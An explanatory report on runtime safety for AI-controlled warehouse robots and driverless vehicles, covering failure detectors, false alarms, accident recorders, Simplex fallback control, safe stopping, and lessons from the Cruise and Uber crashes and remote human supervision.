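Conformal prediction uses successful runs to choose the detector score that triggers an alarm. In the simplest version, engineers record the highest score in each of M successful runs and set the threshold near the top of that list. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, the chance of a false alarm during it stays below a chosen rate. By the formula Römer and colleagues give, the lowest rate this method can guarantee is 1/(M + 1). With ten runs that is about 9%, and reaching one in a thousand takes 999 runs. Their best settings used a more sensitive threshold without this guarantee, which helps explain the 30% false alarms on the rope task.

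An operator can hardly collect 999 runs for every new task. *SAFE* (2025) instead trained one detector on a controller's internal features across many tasks. In simulation, a failed run scored higher than a successful one about 78% of the time on unseen tasks, compared with 81% on tasks in the training set. The detector added less than a millisecond per step. The study also tested the detector on a real arm, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks.

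The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on a two-armed robot that folded towels and cleaned up spills. The best balanced accuracy averaged about 74%. They set thresholds in familiar conditions, then gave the robot a crumpled towel or one in a new colour. Most detectors did worse, and sometimes they flagged nearly all successful runs as failures. An operator should therefore recalibrate the detector after the same changes that require a review of a separation limit.

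### Repeated checks and false alarms

A monitor that misses a violation may catch it at the next check. If each check catches 60% of violations, close to the 61.3% in the simulation by Qin and colleagues, and the checks are independent, three checks together miss 0.4³ = 6.4% and catch 93.6%.

But the cause of a miss often persists from one check to the next. Suppose a shelf hides the person in 30% of cases, and the monitor never detects anyone there. If a single check catches 60% of all cases, it must catch about 86% of those where the person isn't hidden. Three checks together catch 69.8%, and further checks can't raise the total above 70%.

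A second monitor helps most when it misses different failures from the first. In a simulated test by Liu and colleagues with 75 failed runs, the score based on current images missed 30 failures and the score based on predicted results missed 17. If the misses were independent, both scores would have missed about seven of the same failures (30 × 17 / 75), but they shared 13. This overlap is unsurprising because both scores rely on the same learned image features. A laser scanner or force sensor would complement a camera better than another program analysing the same images.

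Combining monitors also means choosing between catching more failures and raising fewer false alarms. In that test, accepting an alarm from either score caught 62 of the 75 failures and wrongly flagged 21 of the 75 successful runs. Requiring alarms from both would have caught 41 failures and wrongly flagged six successful runs.

Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose each robot's monitor makes 10 checks a second and gives one false alarm per million checks. A single robot would produce a false alarm about every 28 hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots would make 36 million checks an hour and produce 36 false alarms an hour, or 864 a day, adding to supervisors' workload. If the fleet also made ten dangerous mistakes a day and the monitors caught every one, only about 1% of the alarms would be real.

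The failure detectors would raise far more false alarms. Researchers usually count these per run. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), for example, counts a false alarm if the detector raises a warning at any step of a successful run. If each of the fleet's million daily requests were one run and most succeeded, a 7% false-alarm rate would mean nearly 70,000 false alarms a day.

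Engineers can reduce this number by requiring the score to stay high for several checks, as Ahmed and colleagues did. This helps less than it would if the errors were independent, because consecutive images are nearly identical. Waiting for three checks instead of one also adds 0.2 seconds. If a person and a robot were approaching each other at 2.6 metres a second, that delay would add 52 centimetres to the separation distance.

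The best setting depends on the danger. Römer and colleagues note that a misplaced object in logistics is often harmless, while a person has to check every false warning. In collaborative assembly, getting warnings earlier may justify having more false ones. The warehouse has both situations, so its monitor could wait for several checks before reporting a missed grip but should react at once to a person.

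### Fleet-level indicators

Some dangers are visible only in fleet-wide totals. Suppose the warehouse defines a near miss as a robot still moving while a person is inside the separation distance, without any contact, and the fleet averages 40 a day. Each robot then has one about every 25 days. If a software update raises the total to 60 a day, each robot has one about every 17 days, a change nobody watching a single robot would notice. If near misses occur independently, the fleet's daily count normally varies by about √40, or six, so a rise of 20 is obvious because it is more than three times the usual variation.

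The location of events also matters. If 30 robots each have one near miss at the corner of aisle 14, each robot's log contains a single minor event, but a map of all the events would show a blind corner that needs a mirror or a lower speed limit.

The operator can use the same arithmetic to decide how long to test an update on part of the fleet. With 100 robots, the operator would expect four near misses a day, or six if the update is as harmful as in the example. The difference could easily be due to chance after two days (8 against 12), but would be hard to explain by chance after two weeks (56 against 84).

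Raw counts of near misses can mislead, since they may rise in a busy December when more people are in the aisles. The number of near misses per 1,000 encounters between a robot and a person is a better indicator, but a detection fault can lower this rate or leave it looking normal. For example, if new scanner firmware misses half the people in the aisles, the robots record fewer near misses and fewer encounters. The operator should therefore compare the robots' count of encounters with an independent count, such as one from ceiling cameras, and investigate a sudden improvement as seriously as a sudden deterioration.

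### What an investigator needs

When somebody is hurt, investigators need to establish what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged an accident with volunteers, one of them wearing a powered upper-body frame. Other volunteers acted as investigators, interviewing the wearer and witnesses and considering their answers alongside data from the robot's recorder.

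The researchers call this recorder an ethical black box. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) proposes that every robot should have one that continuously records sensor inputs, motor outputs and internal status, and *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) offers a draft open standard for it. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) would also record the internal states of the component that judges whether an action is acceptable, so that investigators can find out why it made a wrong decision. In the warehouse, the corresponding component is the approval gate.

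| Record | What to store | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Images, scanner distances, contact forces | Whether the person was visible, and how close |
| Model version | Checksums of the learned controller, prompts and firmware | Whether the robot ran the approved software |
| Rules in force | Settings version, environment, who last changed them | Which limits applied |
| Gate decision | The request, the result and any modification | Whether the gate allowed the action |
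| Motor data | Commands received, their source, measured movement | Whether the robot did what the gate allowed |
| Intervention | Alarms, stops and overrides, with their source | Who or what reacted |
| Timing | A time stamp from one shared clock on every entry | The order of events |

Timestamps need particular care. If the clocks in the scanner and the brake controller differ by 0.2 seconds, the record may show the robot braking before the scanner detected the person.

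Ahmed and colleagues also had a language model write a short explanation of each failure from the controller's named features. On the stove task, the model identified the right failure in three of the eight cases they could score. These explanations may help an engineer decide where to look, but the operator should still keep the original data.

### Attack, software fault or misconfiguration

Suppose a robot hits a packer's ankle at 1.6 metres a second in an aisle where the limit is 1.0. The injury is the same whatever the cause, but the records can differ:

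| Record | Attack | Software fault | Misconfiguration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in force | Approved settings, limit 1.0 | Approved settings, limit 1.0 | Settings for the fenced test hall, limit 2.0 |
| Gate decision | No matching request | Allowed at 1.0 | Allowed at 1.6 |
| Motor command | 1.6, from an unregistered program | 1.6, from the normal motor software | 1.6, as the gate allowed |
| Last change | None on record | Motor software update two days earlier | A manager loaded the wrong file that morning |
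| Repair | Close the route and look for other affected robots | Withdraw the update | Restore the file and block test settings in shared aisles |

The gate's log alone would not be enough, because it omits the attacker's command and, in the software fault, shows a proper approval. Comparing the log with the motor data reveals both problems, so the recorder needs its own connection to the motors.

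Sometimes even a robot's full record does not show the cause of an incident. An attacker with the manager's password could load the test-hall settings, and the robot's data would look like a misconfiguration. Investigators would then need to check the login records, including the device and location used, and interview the manager. That is a good reason to combine data with interviews, as Winfield and colleagues did.

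An attacker may also edit the log. Each entry can include a checksum of the one before it, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain. Someone who controls the robot could recalculate the whole chain, but if the robot sends its latest checksum to a separate server every few seconds, the new chain won't match the checksums saved there. This protects only past entries, so an attacker could still make the robot record false data from then on. Footage from a ceiling camera would help expose false data.

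### Storage and workers' privacy

Keeping everything is impractical. Three cameras each recording at 5 megabits a second would generate about 162 gigabytes per robot per day. For 1,000 robots, six months of video would take up about 30 petabytes. Records of positions, speeds, forces and gate decisions are much smaller. At 2 kilobytes a second per robot, a year of these records for the fleet would take up about 63 terabytes, which a company could easily store.

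*Robot Accident Investigation* expects the recorder to overwrite its oldest data. Aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours, while those in cars may keep as little as 30 seconds. Thirty seconds may be enough when a collision triggers an alarm, but not when a packer reports at the end of a shift that a robot brushed against her that morning. Storing 24 hours of video on the robot would cover that case, and the 162 gigabytes required would fit on an ordinary drive. The system can also keep a minute of video around each alarm for longer. With 864 false alarms a day, those clips add about 97 gigabytes a day across the fleet.

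These recordings also show people at work all day, including how fast they pack and how often they rest. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* leaves open what to record, how often, over what period, and how to keep the data private. A warehouse could blur faces in saved clips and unlock the originals only when both the safety manager and a workers' representative agree. It should ban using the recordings to judge anyone's pace, and it should give an injured worker access to the record of the accident.

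Records of workers' movements can identify people even without names, because anyone with the staff rota can work out who stood at packing station 12 all morning. The operator does not need to keep these records for long. It can total each day's encounters and near misses for every aisle, keep those totals, and delete the movement records except those around an alarm or a reported incident.

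## Slowing, stopping or recovering automatically

Logs help after an accident, but while one is developing, an alarm helps only if something changes how the robot moves. The mildest automatic response limits a single command, and a stronger one slows the whole robot for a while. The system can also switch to a simpler controller, stop the robot, or move it from a bad position to one where it can continue working. Each of these responses disrupts the work more than the one before it, and can also be more dangerous.

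### Limiting a command

Engineers often limit commands with a control barrier function. This is a quantity, usually written h, that is positive while the machine is inside a limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The system acts well before h reaches zero, because it lets h shrink only in proportion to what is left:

dh/dt ≥ −k × h

Suppose a robot must stay more than 0.5 metres from a person (a round number, separate from the warehouse's 1.4-metre limit) and is now 2 metres away. Then h = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 metres. If the person stands still, h shrinks at the speed of the robot's approach. With a rate constant k of 1 per second, the robot may approach at no more than 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 metres a second. If the learned controller commands 2 metres a second, the filter cuts that to 1.5.

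The robot's maximum allowed speed falls as it nears the person, from 0.5 metres a second at 1 metre away to 0.1 at 60 centimetres. Moving at the maximum speed, it takes about 2.7 seconds to get from 2 metres away to 60 centimetres, and in theory it never quite reaches the half-metre limit.

When a robot can move in more than one dimension, the filter picks the permitted command closest to the one requested. A robot driving at 2 metres a second at 60 degrees to the line between it and a person approaches the person at only 1 metre a second, so the filter doesn't change its command. Parma and colleagues got extra output from such a filter, probably in part because it lets robots go around people.

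The figure of 1.5 metres a second assumes that the person is still, the sensors are accurate, and the robot can change speed at once. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second, h shrinks at the sum of the two speeds. The robot's approach speed must then be at most 1.5 − 1.6 = −0.1 metres a second, so it has to back away. If the sensor overstates the gap by 20 centimetres, the robot will creep to within 30 centimetres of the person while the filter reports no violation.

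The third assumption limits the choice of k. The warehouse robots brake at 2.5 metres per second squared (they stop from 1 metre a second in 0.4 seconds). To follow the falling cap, a robot must decelerate at k times its current speed. At 2 metres a second, that means 2 metres per second squared with k = 1, which is within the robot's limit, but 6 with k = 3. With k = 3, the filter would first cut the commanded speed at a gap of 1.17 metres and the robot would need 0.8 metres to stop, leaving it 37 centimetres from the person.

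A low k is safe but makes the robot slow down earlier than necessary. With k = 1, a robot moving at 2 metres a second has to start slowing when it is 2.5 metres away, though with perfect brakes and sensors it could wait until 1.3 metres. An engineer who knows the brakes well can include their performance in the barrier function and recover some of that distance.

Sometimes the filter cannot find a command that satisfies every limit. If one person walks up to the robot from the front while another stands half a metre behind it, the first limit requires the robot to reverse and the second forbids it. The designer has to specify what the robot does in such cases, usually a stop.

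### Slowing the whole robot

Unlike limiting a command, slowing changes how the robot works until conditions improve. A robot might run at half speed while its camera shows something unfamiliar, or while people are restocking the aisle. Halving the speed cuts both the energy in a collision and the braking distance to a quarter. For the warehouse robots, it would reduce the required separation from 1.4 metres to 0.88 metres.

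But a robot moving at half speed also occupies a busy crossing for twice as long, and if it is holding a box at shelf height, the box stays up there twice as long. A learned controller may also do worse at half speed if it was trained only at full speed, because objects swing, slide and settle differently when moved slowly. The operator therefore has to test the slow mode separately.

### Switching to a simpler controller

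A learned controller may be too complex for anyone to verify. Sifakis and Harel argue in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (2022) that traditional risk analysis assumes engineers can list the causes of danger during design, which is unrealistic for a machine in an unpredictable environment. They describe a trend towards assurance at run time and favour designs that combine machine learning with conventional models.

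The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, is an early way of combining a complex component with a trustworthy one. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine, and a less capable fallback controller is simple enough for engineers to verify. Decision logic monitors the machine and switches to the fallback before the main controller can put the machine in a state from which the fallback couldn't recover it. Sha's original purpose was to let engineers upgrade control software on a running system, since a bad upgrade would then only reduce performance.

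The standards body ASTM International applied the same idea to drones in F3269, a standard first published in 2017 and revised in 2021 to cover aircraft more widely. The standard calls the idea run-time assurance. The "complex function" is the part that engineers cannot verify in the usual way, such as a learned controller. An input manager checks the data that the safety monitor needs. The monitor compares the aircraft's state with its limits, and a switch can pass control to one of several recovery functions, such as holding position, returning or landing. Engineers must assure the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions to a level that suits the danger. They can then use a complex function that would not meet that level on its own.

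The hard part is choosing when to switch to the fallback. Engineers first work out the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the machine within its limits. The monitor must switch while the machine is still inside that set, with enough margin for anything that could happen before the fallback takes effect.

For example, a drone might fly towards the edge of its permitted area at 15 metres a second. Its fallback controller brakes at 3 metres per second squared, so it needs 15² / (2 × 3) = 37.5 metres to stop. The monitor checks ten times a second and switching controllers takes another 0.4 seconds, so the drone may travel 7.5 metres before it starts to brake. Its position estimate may also be wrong by 5 metres. The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback controller 50 metres from the edge. If a tailwind halved the braking, that distance would be 87.5 metres.

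On a site 500 metres square, a 50-metre margin on every side leaves the main controller 64% of the area. At 10 metres a second, the margin shrinks to about 27 metres and the usable share rises to 80%. A switching point that depends on speed therefore lets the same drone do more work than a fixed boundary would, with the same protection.

Engineers also need a rule for returning control to the main controller. If it regained control as soon as the drone was 50 metres from the edge, it could steer straight back towards the edge and trigger the fallback again, many times a minute. A common remedy is to wait until the drone is farther away, say 70 metres, before returning control.

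Simplex can only protect limits that the monitor can measure, and it only works if a simple fallback exists. Stopping in a straight line is a good fallback for a wheeled robot in a clear aisle. A humanoid's fallback has to keep the robot upright, so the fallback needs a balance controller, which is hard to verify.

### When stopping is dangerous

Machine builders distinguish three kinds of stop, defined in the electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1. A category 0 stop removes power from the motors at once. A category 1 stop uses the motors to bring the machine to rest under control, then removes their power. A category 2 stop also uses the motors to bring the machine to rest but leaves them powered, so an arm can hold its position.

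The right stop category depends on what the machine is doing. A robot that holds boxes by suction may drop them in a category 0 stop, because the vacuum pump also loses power. A category 2 stop keeps hold of the box but leaves it hanging wherever the arm stopped, possibly above a packer. A humanoid falls over if it loses power, and if it needs two seconds to kneel first, it is still moving during that time. A driverless car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. A robot that stops while lifting a patient out of bed leaves the patient hanging in a sling, and a nurse may have no quick way to get them down.

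Shutting down at preset limits was often enough for earlier robots because engineers could anticipate most risks, the researcher Alexander Robey says in *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, an article from the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory, the GRASP Lab. A welding robot in a cage has a few known positions and nobody near it, while a warehouse robot could be in almost any position when something goes wrong.

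### When permission ends partway through

A robot can lose permission to continue a task even when it is working properly and nobody is in danger, for example because a customer cancelled the order or a manager closed the aisle. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026), an article in the trade magazine Automation World, distinguishes this case from a fault or a hazard. A physical action is not "atomic", meaning that it can stop halfway and leave a problem behind, so the operator needs to approve in advance a way for the robot to exit the action.

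The distinction is useful because the robot has a different amount of time to stop in each case. If a person is in the way, even a tenth of a second matters. If a sensor has failed, the robot's measurements may be unreliable, so taking a long time to stop is risky. If the robot has only lost permission, it can still see and move normally, and can take ten seconds to put a box down properly. If an operator connects all three cases to the same emergency stop, robots that have only lost permission will be left holding boxes in the air for no benefit.

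Exits for the warehouse might look like this:

| Where the robot is when permission ends | Approved exit |
|---|---|
| Driving without a load | Brake and wait, clear of doors and fire routes |
| Gripper closed on a box that is still on the shelf | Open the gripper and draw the arm back |
| Box halfway off the shelf | Finish pulling it out, lower it onto the robot's base, then wait |
| Carrying a box | Lower it onto the base, then brake and wait |
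| Setting a box down at a packing station | Finish, unless a hand is in the way |
| In contact with a person | Stop pushing and don't drive until somebody has looked |

Some of these exits may already exist. Gill-Lakhowal mentions PackML, ISA-88 (a standard for batch production), fail positions and existing safety functions, but wants the operator to verify how much they cover. The OPC Foundation describes PackML as a standard model of the states of an automated machine on a production line. Its states include holding, stopping and aborting. Every machine on the line can use the same state names, but someone still has to specify what a robot does in the "stopping" state when it has a box halfway off a shelf.

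The article's best idea is to test the robot by withdrawing authorisation at random moments and comparing what it does with the approved exit. Random timing matters because an engineer who chooses the moments will choose ones that the exit plan already covers. Suppose a pick takes 20 seconds and the box is halfway off the shelf for two of them. Thirty random withdrawals would miss that phase only about 4% of the time. If a dangerous phase lasted 0.2 seconds, thirty tests would miss it 74% of the time, and it would take 299 to have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. The operator should therefore add tests aimed at any short phase it already knows to be awkward, such as the moment the gripper lets go.

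Gill-Lakhowal also wants a record of how quickly the withdrawal reaches the actuator, who approved the exit, and what authority the robot had throughout. The withdrawal can take effect dangerously late when a learned controller issues up to two seconds of movement at a time. If withdrawing permission only blocks the next batch, a robot driving at 1 metre a second could travel 2 metres after losing its authority to move.

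### Which failures a robot can recover from

An exit plan assumes that recovery is possible. Liu and Liu (2026), writing about clinical machines in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, argue that a machine should have authority to act only if it is competent and people could recover from its credible failures. They divide recoverability into four parts: somebody or something can detect the failure, can interrupt it, and can reverse it or compensate for it clinically, and its consequences are limited.

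Their example is repositioning a patient. If a condition isn't met, the robot is restricted, redesigned or refused the task. A hospital might find that a robot can detect when a patient starts to slip but cannot hold the patient safely halfway through a turn. It could restrict the robot to patients who can support themselves, add a support that catches the patient, or leave the job to nurses. By this reasoning, a robot that turns patients correctly 99.9% of the time might get less freedom than one that delivers towels correctly 95% of the time, because mislaying a towel doesn't injure anyone.

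Taken strictly, the conditions would rule out too much. Nobody can reverse a fatal car crash, yet regulators allow driverless cars because they judge the chance of one to be low enough. A system that very rarely fails should be given some authority even when the failure would be permanent. The framework is also conceptual, and Liu and Liu acknowledge that it needs empirical validation. It works best as a set of questions to ask about each action. In the warehouse, asking them would lead to tighter limits on lifting a crate of glass jars above a walkway than beside a wall, even if the robot is equally good at both.

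*Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, which concerns software agents in medicine, adds that individually reasonable actions can use up the ways of correcting a mistake. It recommends restricting an agent's authority before none are left. A robot can have the same problem. For example, it might fill its base with boxes and then lift one more. Each pick is reasonable on its own, but if the robot then has to stop, it has nowhere to put the last box down. A rule that always keeps one space free would prevent this. Like the Simplex switching point, the rule takes effect while the fallback still works.

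### Starting again after a stop

The University of York's *Handling change during operation* describes a manufacturing robot that suspends all movement when an unexpected action occurs. In the simpler of two cases, a person confirms that they have dealt with the problem and the robot continues with the next action. In the other, the error blocks the robot, the person or both. The time to restore the cell varies widely depending on when the error happens, so identical jobs can take very different times.

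Automatic restarts are reasonable when the robot can detect what caused the stop and confirm that it has gone. If a packer steps into the aisle and out again, the robot can continue once its scanner no longer detects anyone, and requiring a supervisor each time would be unnecessary. Ordinary machine-safety practice is stricter after an emergency stop. Releasing the button must not restart the machine, and a person has to give a separate command. The robot should also measure its surroundings again and discard its old plan, because the box it was reaching for may have moved.

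The dangerous restarts are those where the robot misunderstands why it stopped. A Cruise taxi did this in 2023.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman on a crossing, knocking her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by the company Cruise, and fled. The taxi braked hard, ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, travelling about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 miles an hour, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023).

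Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the software was designed to either leave the traffic lane or stay put after a collision, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case, it pulled over because it wrongly classified the impact as a collision from the side.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the timing from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The woman entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Braking at that moment would have avoided contact, but the taxi sped up slightly and sent its first braking command about half a second later. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and started moving again about a twentieth of a second later. Remote assistants connected within five seconds and found it already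 pulling over.

The taxi stopped for the second time because the woman's body resisted its motion. A front wheel spun, and the software treated this as a problem with the car's ability to move and slowed the car to a halt. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them as part of a person.

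Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so every part seems to have worked as built. The first stop was the right response, but the decision to move again relied on perception that had just lost track of the woman, and nothing independent checked whether the space under the car was empty. In Simplex terms, the recovery function was no more trustworthy than the system whose failures it was meant to handle. The wheel-slip check wasn't designed to find people, but it helped because it used evidence that didn't come from the cameras.

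The California DMV found that the movement increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it. Koopman has no doubt that it made the woman's injuries much worse. The reports don't separate the harm done by each of the two impacts from the harm done by the dragging.

### What Cruise reported, and what followed

Cruise met the DMV the next day and played a video that ended at the taxi's first stop. The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. The law firm's report, as Koopman summarises it, attributes the omission partly to a poor internet connection and partly to employees who did not raise the subject. More than 100 people at the company, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging by the time of these discussions.

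Cruise's dealings with the federal road-safety agency NHTSA had worse legal consequences. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California describes the events in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. On a video call that morning, the part of the footage showing the dragging failed to play. That afternoon, Cruise filed a report that left out the dragging, although it was required to include a written account of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but it didn't correct the report or mention the dragging in the next one, ten days after the crash.

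On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit, saying that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless fleet nationwide. In November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said the update would have kept the taxi where it was. The chief executive resigned, and the company later cut 24% of its workforce. In September 2024, NHTSA announced a $1.5 million penalty, quarterly meetings about Cruise's operations, and a plan to improve its crash reporting. Two months later, Cruise admitted providing a false record with intent to influence the investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business. It cited the time and resources the work would need, so the crash may have been only one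 reason.

Cruise's update dealt with the situation that had occurred, in which a person was low on the ground in front of the car. Koopman proposes a broader rule that after a collision, the car should not move until it has established where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who might be underneath. He also thinks a brief wait for remote assistance is justified. The broader rule is better because it also covers accidents that nobody has simulated.

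Warehouse robots need a similar rule after any contact with a person. But if a robot has pinned somebody against a shelf, standing still prolongs the injury, so the motors should also stop pushing, and workers need a way to move the robot by hand.

### What a needless stop costs

Cruise had a reason to prefer that its cars keep moving, because a stationary car can block a fire engine or cause another crash. People in San Francisco had also complained loudly about stranded robotaxis, a line of which clogged streets in North Beach in August 2023. Koopman speculates that this criticism may have influenced the design.

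But waiting after a collision adds little delay overall because collisions are rare. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 touches something once a month and waits 30 seconds for a person to look, the whole fleet waits about 33 times a day and blocks roads for a total of about 17 minutes. Even if some of those waits were on busy roads, the delay would be worth accepting to ensure that no car drives off with somebody underneath.

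Stopping a robot for every alarm becomes less practical as false alarms become more frequent. The warehouse's safety monitors raise an estimated 864 false alarms a day. If each one stops a robot for five minutes until someone clears it, the fleet loses 72 of its 24,000 daily robot-hours, or 0.3%, which the operator can accept. The detectors that predict failed tasks might raise nearly 70,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, the fleet would lose about 5,800 robot-hours, almost a quarter of its time.

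Needless stops can also hurt people. A robot that halts in an aisle may block a fire exit, or packers may step around it into the path of another robot. If someone has to restart each stopped robot in person, 864 false alarms a day mean 864 extra trips into aisles where machines are moving. Workers who see robots stop needlessly all day will also be tempted to tape over a sensor, which removes the protection when the danger is real.

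The operator can avoid much of this by giving each type of alarm its own response. The robot should stop at once when a person is inside the separation distance, and it can restart by itself when the aisle is clear. For an unfamiliar camera image, it might only halve its speed. When a detector predicts a failed grip, the robot can put the box down and try again, which takes perhaps ten seconds and no human help. At ten seconds each, 70,000 false alarms would take up about 194 robot-hours a day, or 0.8% of the fleet's time. Contact with a person is the only event after which every robot should wait for someone to check it, however much work this delays.

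## Human supervision of machines and fleets

A robot that stops and waits for a person needs someone who is available, understands what has happened and has time to change the outcome. Time is usually the hardest of these to provide, because the person has to notice the problem, work out what it is and act, and the machine then has to respond. Companies arrange human control in five main ways, which leave people very different amounts of time.

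| Form of control | How long the person has | Hazards they can still affect | Hazards they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | As long as the machine can safely wait | A wrong destination, an overweight box, a closed aisle | Someone who steps in after the approval |
| Continuous watching | A few seconds, if the person is looking | A vehicle that fails to slow for something well ahead | A person who appears at close range |
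| Remote assistance on request | Seconds to minutes after the machine calls | A blocked route, a confusing junction, a stuck gripper | Any danger the machine hasn't recognised |
| Remote driving | Seconds, less the delay in the video and commands | A stranded vehicle that has to move a few metres | A collision at road speed |
| Stop button on site | About a second if the button is within reach | A caught sleeve, a leak, a robot pushing against someone | The first impact |

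In February and March 2026, seven driverless-vehicle companies described their remote staff in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. According to *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the trucking company's remote specialists can only give a truck information or advice. Motional's letter describes a process closer to advance approval. A Motional vehicle stops at, for example, a confusing pickup area and sends a remote agent a proposed plan, which the agent approves or replaces. The vehicle checks its surroundings again before it moves.

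An approval can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the letters by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation involving a Waymo vehicle that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. All seven companies had told the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal Uber crash, includes one measured response time for a supervisor who was supposed to watch continuously. Earlier in the trip, she took control three seconds after the car sounded a routine alert. This is a single measurement from one person, and the alert meant she didn't have to notice the problem herself. A warehouse robot moving at 1 metre a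 second would travel 3 metres in that time, more than twice its 1.4-metre separation distance, so a person watching it cannot replace its scanner.

Remote assistants usually don't watch the vehicles. Waymo wrote in its letter that its agents wait in a pool until a vehicle sends a question, and that they answer in "a matter of seconds" on average. Most of the time, the vehicle resolves the question itself before the agent replies. Even a fast answer can come too late, as when Cruise's remote assistants connected to a car that was already dragging a pedestrian.

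Remote driving is more sensitive to delay. Motional told the senator's office that information takes about 300 milliseconds to travel from vehicle to agent and 80 milliseconds back. Motional doesn't allow remote driving, but with those delays a car at 45 miles an hour would travel 7.6 metres before a remote driver's response to a hazard took effect, even if the driver reacted instantly. At 10 miles an hour it would travel 1.7 metres. Tesla said in its letter that it limits its remote drivers to 10 miles an hour. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and only as a last resort to move it out of a bad position.

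A worker on site with a stop button can respond to things the robot's sensors may not recognise, such as a sleeve caught in a gripper. But the button has to be close, because someone walking at 1.6 metres a second takes five seconds to reach one 8 metres away, which is long enough for a robot to badly injure an arm.

### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, and a supervisor sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds:

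| Seconds before impact | The car's system | The supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected the woman | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switched between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 2.1 | Passed the last point where full braking could stop the car in time | Still looking down |
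| 1.2 | Recognised an imminent collision and held back its brakes for a second | Looked up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Began to steer |
| 0 | Hit the woman at 39 miles an hour | Braked 0.7 seconds later |

The system failed to predict the woman's path because it discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When the system detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, because Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It didn't alert the supervisor during that second. Afterwards it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, so it did not brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

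Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the test system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

The design therefore relied on the supervisor to handle an emergency that the system recognised 0.9 seconds too late to stop the car. To prevent the crash, she had to notice the woman herself. The NTSB estimates that an attentive supervisor would have had two to four seconds to detect the woman and respond. But this supervisor's phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes.

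The supervisor had completed at least three weeks of training, had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and had received a performance award from Uber. Uber filmed her as she worked, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Managers still caught 18 supervisors breaking the phone rule this way in less than a year. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her recordings before the crash.

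A manager could probably have caught her inattention by looking at ten random frames from the moving part of that trip. About three would have shown her looking down, and there was only a 2% chance that none would. Uber had also removed the second person from its test cars about five months before the trip. When it resumed testing, it put two people back in each car and began monitoring their attention in real time.

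### What a supervisor needs

Stanford Law School lists information, time, training and authority as the conditions for human oversight. The Uber supervisor had the training and authority to take over, but the system gave her no useful warning. Ono similarly argues that factory workers' right to make decisions is ineffective without a usable interface. In the warehouse, a supervisor answering a call should see the robot's load, its proposed next action, and who is nearby. A camera image alone might not show that the box contains bleach.

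Supervisors also need enough rest to pay attention. May Mobility's letter describes a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks. Neither company published evidence that its schedule keeps people alert. An operator could compare its supervisors' response times and errors in the first and last hours of a shift, then shorten the shift if performance declines.

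Training should match the decisions a person will make. Waymo certifies its agents separately for each type of request and retrains them every six months. It also measures how long they take to handle requests, which helps with staffing but could encourage hasty approvals. A warehouse that sets a target of two minutes per call should not apply it to calls where the supervisor stops a robot or asks a colleague to look.

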